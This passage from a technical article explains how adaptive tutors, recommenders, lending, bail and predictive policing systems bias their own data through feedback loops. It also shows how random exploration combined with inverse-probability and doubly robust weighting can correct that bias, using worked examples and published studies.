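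In the other, simpler example, students answer at random, and a researcher tests two models on each student's last few answers. The correct model predicts success with probability 0.5, and a wrong one predicts 0.7. Under the three-in-a-row rule, every student who finishes ends with three correct answers, so the wrong model fits those answers better.

### Choosing questions to suit the student

Pelánek and colleagues also had data from real users of their website for practising geography. Its questions ask users to name a highlighted place or locate a named one, and some are multiple choice. The site could choose the place at random or to suit the user, and could choose the wrong options at random or pick the most confusing ones. The team randomly assigned users to the four resulting versions and collected between 200,000 and 250,000 answers from each version.

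They then compared four ways of predicting the answers: the overall average, the user's own average, the average for the place, and the site's Elo model. They measured the root mean square error (RMSE), which is larger when predictions are further from what happened. As the versions became more adaptive, the errors grew and the differences between the four methods shrank. The user's average and the place's average also switched order in the ranking.

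The models' errors are similar because a tutor that is good at choosing questions produces data on which a good model scores no better than a crude one. Suppose half of the possible questions have a success probability of 0.95 and half 0.35. On a random mixture, a perfect model has an RMSE of 0.37, while a model that always predicts the average, 0.65, has an RMSE of 0.48. If the tutor instead serves only questions with a success probability of 0.65, both models have an RMSE of 0.48.

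The team also estimated how hard each European country was, once from the share of correct answers and once with Elo ratings. Elo separated the easy countries from the hard ones better in the adaptive data, but the choice of data set affected the estimates far more than the choice of method. Because users were assigned at random, the difference between data sets must come from how the site built questions. Not all of that difference is bias, because some questions about the same country were harder in the adaptive versions. Slovakia, for example, is harder to find when Slovenia is among the options than when Portugal is. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these harder questions from the effect of who received which question.

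Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek (2015), in *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, simulated 5,000 students and 200 questions covering two separate skills, so the truth was known. One Elo model had the correct list of which question tested which skill, and another had 50 questions assigned to the wrong skill. Each model in turn chose 50 questions for every student, while the others predicted the same answers. The two looked about equally good on the data the faulty model had collected, but the correct model was better on the data collected by the other models.

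The fault made the selection of practice questions modestly worse. Of the 50 questions that a perfect model would have given a student, the faulty model picked 28.5 on average, the correct model 30.4 and random choice 12.5. But a school that compared the faulty and correct models on its own logs would have seen no reason to switch to the correct one.

### The mistake a tutor cannot discover

Pelánek and colleagues give a starker case. Suppose a tutor's designers wrongly believe that students must master topic A before they can do topic B. In a fractions course, for example, they might require students to master comparing fractions before adding them. Students who can add fractions but have trouble comparing them would be evidence against this rule, but the tutor never gives them addition exercises. Data from more students would not help, because the propensity of an addition exercise is zero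 for the students who could show that the rule is wrong.

A fixed order of exercises can also hide whether students are learning. If each exercise is harder than the last by as much as students have improved, success rates stay level, just as they would if students learned nothing and all the exercises were equally hard. The two situations give identical probabilities of success, so no analysis of the answers can tell them apart. E-gostky's baseline path gave everyone the exercises in the same order, although skipping would have introduced some variation.

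Pelánek and colleagues propose "controlled use of randomization", in which the tutor picks some exercises at random from a sensible set. For example, if a tutor treats comparison as a prerequisite for addition, occasionally giving addition exercises to students who have not mastered comparison would be enough to start testing that assumption. A tutor could also randomize the threshold at which practice ends. Pelánek and colleagues suggest that users might hardly notice a few random items, but they did not test this. They also ask researchers who publish data sets to describe how the system chose what each student saw, which was not usual at the time.

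Random exercises would not fix every feedback loop. Pelánek (2024), in *Adaptive Learning is Hard*, describes one in Umíme, a learning system that more than 15% of Czech schools use. Its mastery test gave less credit for exercises that normally take less time. On some topics students guessed rapidly, which lowered the time estimates and therefore the credit for each exercise. Students then took longer to reach mastery, became frustrated and guessed even more, until guesses made up nearly half of all attempts on some topics. The team fixed the problem by detecting rapid guessing and making the time estimates more stable. E-gostky's forests also relied on solving times, so a similar loop is conceivable there.

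Pelánek adds that the effect of mastery attrition depends heavily on how a particular tutor adapts, and that no universal correction exists.

### Elo ratings that drift apart

Unlike a plain average, Elo ratings account for each student's ability, but they have a problem of their own when the tutor also uses them to choose exercises. In *Keeping Elo alive*, Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025) simulated 1,000 students of constant ability, each giving 1,000 answers to exercises from a pool of 200. Some runs fixed the difficulties at their true values, while others updated them after every answer. The system chose exercises either at random or based on the current ratings.

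In three of the four combinations, the ratings settled close to their true values. In the fourth, where the system both updated the difficulties and chose exercises by rating, strong students' ratings kept rising and weak students' ratings kept falling, although nobody's ability had changed.

Ratings spread apart because the system matches students to exercises using ratings that contain errors. A hard exercise goes more often to students whose ratings are too high. They do worse than predicted, so the exercise's difficulty rating rises further. Strong students receive more exercises whose difficulty is overrated, so they do better than predicted and their ratings rise more than they should. When Bolsinova and colleagues matched students to exercises by true ability and difficulty instead, the spreading stopped, so giving harder exercises to stronger students is not enough to cause it.

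Bolsinova and colleagues solve this by keeping two ratings for every student and every exercise, and using one to choose exercises while updating the other. The ratings then settle, but they took about five times as long as ordinary ratings did with randomly chosen exercises.

In practice the drift can be slow. The simulation used a constant step size $K$, whereas many real systems shrink $K$ as answers accumulate, until the difficulty ratings hardly move. *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* (2020) found the problem in data from an online practice system, but the spread of the ability ratings grew by only about 3% in four years.

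New exercises are more vulnerable, because nobody knows their difficulty yet. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, simulated a bank of 180 exercises that all started with the same rating and received 200 answers each on average. Every student first got some random exercises and then adaptive ones, in varying proportions. For exercises that each tested a single skill, the results were as follows, with ranges covering different numbers of students:

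| Share of exercises chosen adaptively | Error in difficulty (RMSE) | Exercises with fewer than 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0% |
| One third | 0.19–0.20 | 0% |
| Half | 0.20–0.22 | Under 0.1% |
| Two thirds | 0.22–0.26 | 2–3% |
| All | 0.42–0.56 | 12–16% |

The errors in the last row are large, given that the true difficulties had a standard deviation of about 1. Easy exercises were estimated as too easy and hard ones as too hard, the same outward drift. Choosing just the first third of each student's exercises at random removed most of the error. When half the exercises in the bank tested two skills at once, fully adaptive selection produced much smaller errors (0.20–0.23), and a mixture of adaptive and random selection did better than purely random selection.

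Zhang and colleagues set the system's target at a 50% chance of success, the setting at which Bolsinova and colleagues found the drift strongest. Practice systems for children usually have a higher target, so their drift may be weaker.

Ratings can also drift for reasons unrelated to selection. Prowise Learn, a Dutch practice system, collects about a million answers a day. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average difficulty rating in one Prowise Learn game fell from 5 to −4 in two years. The rating fell because the children were learning, and the Elo rule lowers an exercise's rating by one point for every point a student gains. Children who returned after a long break then received exercises that were too hard for them. The company now updates difficulty ratings in pairs, one up and one down, so that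 the average stays constant.

### When students do the skipping

Students also skip exercises themselves, and they are more likely to skip those they expect to get wrong. This makes ordinary exercises look too easy. In the earlier example, twenty of the forty weak students would succeed. If ten of the other twenty skip the exercise, the recorded success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A tutor such as E-gostky has the opposite effect, making ordinary exercises look too hard, because it mostly skips those it predicts a student will get right.

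The inputs a tutor saves can explain why it skipped an exercise, but not why a student did. She may have been bored or anxious, or privately judged her chances of getting it right. Exploration does not solve this, because the tutor can offer the exercise again but cannot make her answer it.

A student's decision to skip an exercise is itself information about the student. *A Problem that Shouldn't be Skipped* (2025) studied 3,795 children playing a number-sequence game on a large platform for primary schools. The children could press a question mark to see the answer and move on, and they did so for about 6% of exercises, usually within five seconds. The paper modeled first whether a child attempts the exercise and then whether the attempt is correct, and estimated a separate tendency for each step.

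Children who skipped more also made more mistakes, but the correlation was only 0.41. If skipping were only a sign of low ability, the correlation would have been close to 1. Some children skipped many exercises in a row but answered mostly correctly in between. The scoring may have encouraged this, because children lost coins for a quick wrong answer but not for a skip. Across exercises, the correlation between skips and errors was higher, at almost 0.8, so children did mainly skip the hard ones.

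A tutor will therefore underrate some children if it counts every skip as a wrong answer, and overrate others if it ignores skips. Modelling skips separately reduced the prediction error only slightly in this game, from 0.327 to 0.322. The sample included only children who had skipped at least ten times, in periods when their ratings were stable, so the correlation may differ among children who rarely skip.

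Changing the software may be easier than correcting the data. In an earlier intervention, making the skip button appear later led students to attempt more exercises.

### Neural knowledge tracing

Recent student models often use neural networks that read a student's whole sequence of answers, and they can inherit the same bias. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used network on a public data set in *Disentangled Knowledge Tracing for Alleviating Cognitive Bias*. When the network wrongly gave high scores to students who had failed, the topic was almost always one most students found easy. With hard topics, it made the opposite mistake. It relied too much on the topic's usual success rate and too little on the individual student.

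Zhou and colleagues argue that a tutor using such a model would give weak students exercises that are too hard and strong students exercises of little value, and that the resulting answers would make the model worse. The first claim follows from the errors they found. They illustrate the second, a feedback loop, with an example, but fixed data sets cannot show how fast the loop would develop in a running tutor. Their remedy is to model a student's successes and failures separately, which addresses unbalanced data more than missing answers.

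Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing*, address the missing answers directly. The usual training method minimises the average prediction error on the exercises that students did. They want the average over all the topics a student could have faced at each moment, so they train two additional models, one to estimate the propensity of each topic and one to guess the prediction error where no answer exists. Their estimate of the overall error is the average of

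$$\hat{e} + \frac{o}{\hat{p}}\,(e-\hat{e})$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the guessed error, $e$ the actual one, $\hat{p}$ the estimated propensity, and $o$ is 1 if the student answered and 0 if not. Where there is an answer, it corrects the guess, and it counts for more if answers of that kind are rare.

This method is *doubly robust*, meaning that its estimate is unbiased if either of the two additional models is right. If both are wrong, the bias is at most the average size of the product of their errors, $(1-p/\hat{p})(e-\hat{e})$, where $p$ is the true propensity. For example, if the true propensity is 0.10, the estimated propensity is 0.125 and the guessed error is off by 0.1, the bias is 0.02, a fifth of the bias from using the guess alone. Small propensities make the estimate unstable, so Zhan and colleagues add a penalty that discourages abrupt changes in the model's representation of a student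 from one step to the next. They report that the method improved several leading models on nine data sets from real students.

Those data sets contain no answers to exercises that students never did, so better predictions on them are only indirect evidence that the method predicts the missing answers correctly. The propensities are also estimates, learned from logs that mix the tutor's choices with the students' own. If a tutor never serves a topic to a certain kind of student, $p$ is zero and the first factor in the product is 1, whatever the value of $\hat{p}$, so the whole error of the guess remains.

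## The same loop in recommendation, lending and policing

A tutor withholds exercises it predicts a student will get right. Most other systems withhold what they predict will turn out badly, such as a film the user would not watch or a loan the borrower would not repay. Their lasting errors are therefore pessimistic, as in the usual hot stove effect, while a tutor's are optimistic.

### Recommendation

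Users can't click on items they never see, so in a recommender's logs, an item that a user never saw looks the same as one she saw and ignored, unless the platform also records what it displayed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this "exposure bias".

Recommenders withhold items less completely than a tutor does, because users can scroll down to an item that the system ranked low. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this. At each step, ten new items arrive and each of 100 users picks one item. A user multiplies the value she expects from each item by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its place in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. She therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if she expects it to be more than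 six times as valuable. Her tastes never change, and she can foresee about 98% of an item's value, so she needs little help choosing.

The team compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on everyone's true preferences. They measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and subtracted the overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should agree to some extent. When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step, it kept rising, with no extra value to users. The comparison is imperfect because the recommenders that retrained had only ten steps of initial data, while the others had fifty.

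Users whose choices had converged most also tended to get less value. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data reduced the convergence and increased the value users got. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing on data collected under one recommender favours similar recommenders. Similarly, the faulty tutor that Nižnan and colleagues simulated looked fine when evaluated on its own logs.

More recent work complicates the idea that these loops always reduce variety. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real purchases on Amazon and listening on the music service Last.fm as the starting point for simulating two years with eight recommenders, retraining each monthly. They also varied from 0 to 1 the probability that a person takes a recommendation instead of choosing for herself.

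After two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had clearly more varied habits, while the differences on Amazon were small. The effect on total sales depended on the data and the algorithm. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for all the sales. On Amazon, one recommender raised it from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance. On Last.fm the changes were mild, and a simple method that recommends items similar to a user's earlier choices increased variety for individuals and overall.

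These results conflict with the earlier simulation less than they seem to. Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders against perfect recommendations, while Barlacchi and colleagues compared them against no recommendations. A recommender can lead people to a narrower range of choices than an ideal one would, but a broader range than they would find alone.

Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's variety fell month after month, however much people relied on recommendations, and they attribute this to the feedback loop. I'd be cautious about that explanation, if only because variety fell even at zero reliance, where nobody follows a recommendation.

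The simulated people who choose for themselves pick mostly from currently popular items and their own past purchases, so their habits would narrow even without a recommender. Comparing levels of reliance on the recommenders gives better evidence of their effect.

### Lending and bail

A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, whereas a student who skips an exercise could still do it next week. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. Bail is the standard example. A risk score predicts whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released, but the records include this outcome only for defendants whom a judge released, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains.

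*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* writes the recorded outcome as $Y = ZY^*$. For bail, $Z$ is 1 if the judge released the defendant and 0 if not, and $Y^*$ is 1 if the defendant would fail to appear once released. A recorded 0 can therefore mean that the defendant came to court or was in jail.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge detains 40 who seem unreliable in person, 16 of whom would have failed to appear if released. Of the 60 she releases, six fail to appear. The true failure-to-appear rate for the whole group is 22%, but the rate among released defendants is 10%. An analyst who ignores $Z$ and counts every 0 as an appearance, including those recorded for the 40 detained defendants, gets 6%.

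Differences between judges can supply some of the missing outcomes. When cases are assigned to judges at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, which works like unplanned exploration. But it doesn't help with the clearest cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom every decision-maker would turn down never enter the labelled data, so the support condition fails for them.

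When outcomes are missing, an analyst could trust the experts' agreement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers a child-maltreatment hotline, where the agency learns the outcome only if a worker decides to investigate the call. It proposes combining observed outcomes with the experts' decisions. In simulations, missing outcomes made every model worse except one that predicted only the human decision, which is never missing. The combined method did best except in its known failure case. Any such method will copy a mistake that the experts consistently share.

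Lenders have long used a similar workaround called reject inference, in which they guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add the guesses to the training data. The crudest version counts all rejected applicants as defaulters. Another scores them with a model fitted to accepted applicants, then raises the predicted default rate because the lender presumably had reasons to reject them.

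For example, a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. Its model predicts that 15% of the other 300, or 45 people, would have defaulted. If the lender doubles that to 90, its estimated default rate for all applicants rises from 8% to 12.5%, and it can't tell from its own records which estimate is closer. Credit-bureau data on how rejected applicants repaid other lenders would add real outcomes, but only for people whom another lender accepted. Fraud screening, for instance at the payments company Stripe, also leaves outcomes unknown for the payments it blocks.

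### Policing

Police can learn about a crime without sending a patrol, because residents call them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes these *reported* incidents from *discovered* ones, which officers find themselves. The paper first uses an urn model to represent the loop with discovered incidents alone.

One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

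When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

Now let the daily probability of discovering a crime be 10% in A and 11% in B. If $x$ is the share of red balls, the expected share of red among newly added balls is

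$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the two crime rates. Starting from $x=0.5$, this gives 47.6%, which is exactly A's share of the crime. But the urn doesn't stop there. Once $x$ has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, because A now has both less crime and fewer patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn eventually sends every patrol to B.

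The shift of patrols to B can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. If each area starts with 100 incidents, B's total must reach about 205,000 before A's share of patrols falls to a third. At one patrol a day, that would take several thousand years. The process is faster when crime rates differ more or when the system discards old incidents.

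Historical records can also start out badly skewed. Ensign and colleagues used data that Lum and Isaac had assembled on drug crime in Oakland, California. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents had 609, and one chosen at random had 7. Yet estimates based on public health data put daily drug crimes at 3.69 in the first and 2.36 in the second. In a simulation of the urn model in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, all patrols eventually went to the first neighbourhood, although it had only 61% of the estimated drug crime in the two neighbourhoods.

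Residents' reports limit the error because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If reports and discoveries have equal weight in the urn, the first neighbourhood's long-run share is about 66% under the formula from Ensign and colleagues. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every neighbourhood, which the researchers doubt.

The urn model fails because it records the number of incidents but not the number of patrols that found them. A tutor would make the same mistake if it judged an exercise by its total number of wrong answers, regardless of how many students had tried it.

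Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some discoveries. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the ball has the other area's colour. Suppose she patrols A on 900 days and B on 100, and discovers a crime on 10% of days in either place. She records about a tenth of the 90 crimes she finds in A and nine-tenths of the ten she finds in B, which is about nine in each. The recorded counts are now equal, matching the equal crime rates, but about 82 of the 100 incidents have been discarded. Weighting each incident in inverse proportion to the patrol rate would have the same effect without discarding any.

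This filter needs no additional patrols, but it still depends on exploration. The officer already chooses her destination at random, with some chance of visiting either area. If she always went to the area with the higher prediction, the filter would have no discoveries from the other area to keep.

That matters for PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crime nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Ensign and colleagues describe police as going to the areas with the highest predictions, but their simulation of PredPol used a weighted coin toss instead. The patrol shares varied wildly between runs without the filter, but stayed around the correct value with it, though they were still noisy.

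*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could skewed historical records alone.

### When decisions change people

So far, the decisions have affected only what the system observes. They can also change the people themselves, or drive them away. Pagan and colleagues, whose "feature" and "ML model" loops describe E-gostky's weekly averages and the refitting of its forests, identify three other kinds. Lending can involve all five:

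| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People from a group with many rejections stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan changes the borrower's ability to repay |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
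| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Only approved applicants have repayment records |

Exploration directly remedies the selection bias that comes from rejecting applicants. By approving a few applicants whom its policy would reject, a lender can learn how such people repay, but it can't learn anything about people who no longer apply.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who didn't receive a recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature loop, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest, but new clicks almost eliminated the error.

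The ML model loop produced accurate predictions quickly for the more interested group but much later for the other. Predictions for the second group improved only because noise in the inputs served as exploration, occasionally leading the platform to recommend the item to some of that group's members.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyses a loop in which recommendations push an individual user's interests toward extremes. In its model, a perfectly accurate recommender often speeds this up. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a pool of items that grows at least linearly. Exploration helps there by varying what people see, whereas a tutor needs it to correct its data. The model is hard to test because nobody observes users' interests directly.

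Accurate predictions also don't guarantee fair exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a ranked list concentrates attention at the top, so a tiny difference in score can cause a large difference in visibility.

### Models that learn from their own labels

A different loop arises when developers train a model on labels that an earlier model produced. For example, people post photos with automatic tags, and a developer later collects those photos to train the next tagging model. Every photo has a label, but some of the labels are the earlier model's mistakes. This differs from selective labels, where the recorded outcomes are true but some are missing.

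Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when such a system stays stable. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels $k$. Suppose that training never shifts a given bias by more than $\delta$ from its level in the training data. Then, however many rounds follow, the model's bias stays within

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the original human level. If the model labels 80% of new examples, the limit is $5\delta$, and if it labels half, the limit is $2\delta$.

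Taori and Hashimoto call a training method with a small $\delta$ "consistently calibrated". For example, suppose two-thirds of the health workers in a set of photos are nurses and one-third are doctors, with nothing to tell them apart. A model that always picks the more likely label tags everyone as a nurse, so the next data set contains too many nurses. A model that tags a random two-thirds as nurses makes more individual mistakes but preserves the proportions.

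Their experiments mostly fit this account. In an image collection that was half dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of new images. In photos of activities where 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted women 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds. When text was generated by random sampling, the average number of quotation marks rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it was generated by searching for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit.

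However, calibration would not solve a tutor's problem. In the earlier example of the sixty strong students, the tutor's estimate was already right for the group but did not identify the ten with a hidden misunderstanding.

Some systems combine both loops. A lender is missing outcomes for the applicants it rejects, and if it fills them in with its model's predictions, it also trains on its own guesses. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes something similar in tests of language-model recommenders over five rounds of retraining. In its main setting, simulated users accept every recommendation, so the system's outputs enter its training data as if users had chosen them.

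With film data, a recommender that used a language model to choose items lost up to 6% of its recall, the share of users' actual choices that it recommended. When half of the added items were users' real choices instead, recall rose by 24%. The share of users for whom the model gave the most weight to one of its own past recommendations also fell, from 86–92% to 45–65%. This agrees with Taori and Hashimoto's result that more human data stabilises the loop.

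The language model also separated users into two increasingly distant groups with nearly identical tastes in genre. A conventional recommender produced little or no such separation. These results may not carry over to current services, because the language model was OPT-6.7B, a small model from 2022, and real users don't accept every recommendation.

### How researchers test remedies

Few researchers test their remedies over repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 records for studies that had applied a remedy to an ML model loop and tested it in a multi-round simulation or with live users. Of the 24 that qualified, 22 concerned recommenders and one, a simulation study, covered loans, healthcare and policing. The search terms favoured recommenders, so the review may have missed work in other fields.

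Many of the other 323 records had nothing to do with these loops, so not all of them were untested remedies. An earlier survey on recommenders' bias toward popular items, which Stoecker and colleagues cite, gives a better indication of the gap. In that survey, 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model.

Of the 24 studies in the review, 14 used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. Six of the seven live-only studies reported only performance measures, such as how often users clicked. A remedy can raise clicks without reducing the bias, so those six studies don't show whether the bias fell.

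## Serving withheld items at random and weighting the results

Most of the outcomes in the earlier sections are missing because a policy always made the same decision about the same kind of case. A system can recover some of them by occasionally making the other decision at random. For this to work, the system must record the probability of each decision, and analysts must use those probabilities to weight the results.

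### The procedure

For a tutor such as E-gostky, the full procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the policy's decision for this student and exercise.
2. If the policy would serve the exercise, serve it. If the policy would skip it, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and serve the exercise anyway if the number is below ε.
3. Log the policy's original decision, the action taken, the propensity and the inputs that the policy used.
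4. If the student does the exercise, record the result.
5. In any later average, test or retraining, count each result 1/propensity times.

The last step is *inverse-probability weighting*, in which a result counts once if the policy would have served the exercise anyway, and ten times if the exercise reached the student only through a 10% override.

The log must record the propensity at the time of the decision. If the school lowers ε from 10% to 5% in January, the explored answers from December must keep their weight of ten. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, call a record of the true probabilities "perfect logging". Without it, an analyst has to estimate the propensities from past data, as Zhan and colleagues did for knowledge tracing, and any error in the estimates carries over into the weights.

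### The class of 100 again

In the class of 100, the tutor skipped an exercise for all sixty strong students, and the recorded success rate was 0.50 instead of 0.77. Suppose the tutor now serves the exercise to a random 10% of them. On average, six strong students do it and 5.7 of them succeed, along with 20 of the forty weak students. The plain average is

$$\frac{20 + 5.7}{40 + 6} \approx 0.56$$

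This removes only about a fifth of the error. Strong students make up 60% of the class but only 13% of those who answered. Counting each of the six ten times restores the right proportions:

$$\frac{20 + 10 \times 5.7}{40 + 10 \times 6} = 0.77$$

Exploration without weighting therefore leaves most of this bias in place. The published description suggests that E-gostky may have pooled its explored answers with the rest. If so, its 10% rule did little to correct the averages.

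The weighted average is less certain than a plain average of 46 answers would be, because six students account for more than half of the total weight. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. The usual formula uses only the weights $w$:

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{40 \times 1^2 + 6 \times 10^2} \approx 16$$

The formula assumes that the heavily weighted answers vary as much as the others. They vary less here because nearly every strong student succeeds, so the true precision is closer to that of 30 answers.

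The school can also use the explored answers to estimate the tutor's rate of false skips, which it cannot do from the ordinary logs. Suppose again that ten of the sixty strong students have a hidden misunderstanding, so that on average 8.5 of the sixty would fail the exercise. Each failure among the explored students then counts as ten false skips. One class is too small for a useful estimate, because there is about a 40% chance that none of its six explored students fails. Ten such classes would yield about 60 explored answers and an estimated rate of around 14%, give or take nine percentage points. The school could still identify misjudged students only among the few who were randomly given the exercise.

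### Stripe's blocked payments

The payments company Stripe used the same procedure on credit-card fraud. Manapat explained why in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018. Stripe's model predicted whether a cardholder would later dispute a payment as fraudulent. Disputes can take two months to arrive, so when the team built a model at the end of December 2013, they trained it on payments up to September and tested it on October's. The results looked good, and Stripe began blocking every payment with a fraud score above 50.

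A year later, the team repeated the process with the same method and features, and the new model was much worse. Manapat's explanation was that the first model had blocked fraud all year, and a blocked payment never becomes a labelled example. He did not think fraudsters had adapted enough to explain such a large drop. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, he wrote that the remaining examples were the kinds of fraud that the old model tended to miss, so a new model would be biased toward those.

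Part of the drop may also have come from the test data. The second October's payments lacked the easily caught fraud too, so a model could look worse on them even if it was just as good. He gave no figures for the drop and described no test that would separate the two causes.

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrated the calculation with what he called "fake numbers". Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of these are fraudulent. Of the 100,000 that score above 50, the system releases 5,000, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Each released payment counts as 20, so an estimated 80,000 of the payments scoring above 50 are fraudulent.

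This gives the two standard measures of a fraud filter. Its *precision*, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, is 80%. Its *recall*, the share of all fraud that it catches, is

$$\frac{80{,}000}{80{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.89$$

That figure describes the blocking rule without exploration. If it released 5% of the payments, the filter would stop 76,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 84%. When the team trained and tested new models, it likewise gave each released payment a weight of 20 and every other payment a weight of 1.

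A uniform 5% release rate lets through payments that are almost certainly fraudulent as often as doubtful ones. In Manapat's improved version, the propensity falls as the fraud score rises. The system releases many payments that score just above 50, fewer at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. Each released payment then has its own weight.

Fraud is much rarer in practice than in Manapat's example, so the estimates are less precise. *How we built it*, a 2023 engineering post from Stripe, puts fraud at around one payment in 1,000 and reports that the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. If the filter caught 800 of the frauds, releasing 5% of the roughly 1,800 blocked payments would produce only about 90 outcomes. The estimate of precision would have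 a margin of error of about ten percentage points, compared with one point in Manapat's example.

If both figures refer to the same pool of payments, they imply that at least half of the blocked payments are legitimate. But the 0.1% depends on how blocked payments would have turned out, and the post doesn't explain how Stripe estimated that. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a payment blocked as high-risk never reaches the card network, so it can't lead to a dispute.

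It is unclear whether Stripe still releases blocked payments at random. Neither the 2023 post nor *Payment fraud detection*, Stripe's guide for businesses, mentions it. The guide describes the false positive rate as hard to measure precisely and recommends trying a new threshold on a sample of payments before using it widely. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (2026), Stripe reports that models customised for individual businesses detect at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives. An outsider would need outcomes for blocked payments to verify that claim.

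### Three ways to use the weights

Suppose that a system makes $n$ decisions and the analyst wants the average outcome if it had served the item every time. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the system served case $i$ and 0 if not, $\pi_i$ the propensity, and $y_i$ the outcome. The basic *inverse-probability* estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{o_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i$$

The weighted estimate is unbiased if every propensity is correct and above zero. However, it divides by the number of decisions, so it depends heavily on how many withheld items the random draw releases. If the draw picks ten strong students instead of six, the estimated success rate for the class is 1.15, which is impossible.

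The *self-normalized* estimator divides by the total weight of the observed cases instead:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i (o_i/\pi_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i o_i/\pi_i}$$

This calculation gave the 0.77 above. It needs the same assumptions, and its result always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. Across many classes of 100, it would average about 0.76.

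The *doubly robust* estimator, which Zhan and colleagues used for prediction errors, works for average outcomes too. Here $\hat y_i$ is a model's prediction for case $i$:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat y_i + \frac{o_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-\hat y_i)\right]$$

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied doubly robust estimation, which statisticians had long used, to logs of automated decisions. The method needs either the propensities or the predictions to be correct. A system that explores and logs properly records the correct propensities, but good predictions still help by making the estimate less variable.

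The table shows how each estimator's result for the class varies with the number of strong students who happen to get the exercise. The doubly robust columns use either 0.68, the earlier figure based on the distorted average, or the correct 0.95 as the prediction for strong students. The first four rows assume that 95% of the strong students who answer succeed, and the last row also includes chance variation in their answers.

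| Strong students served | Inverse-probability | Self-normalized | Doubly robust, predicting 0.68 | Doubly robust, predicting 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
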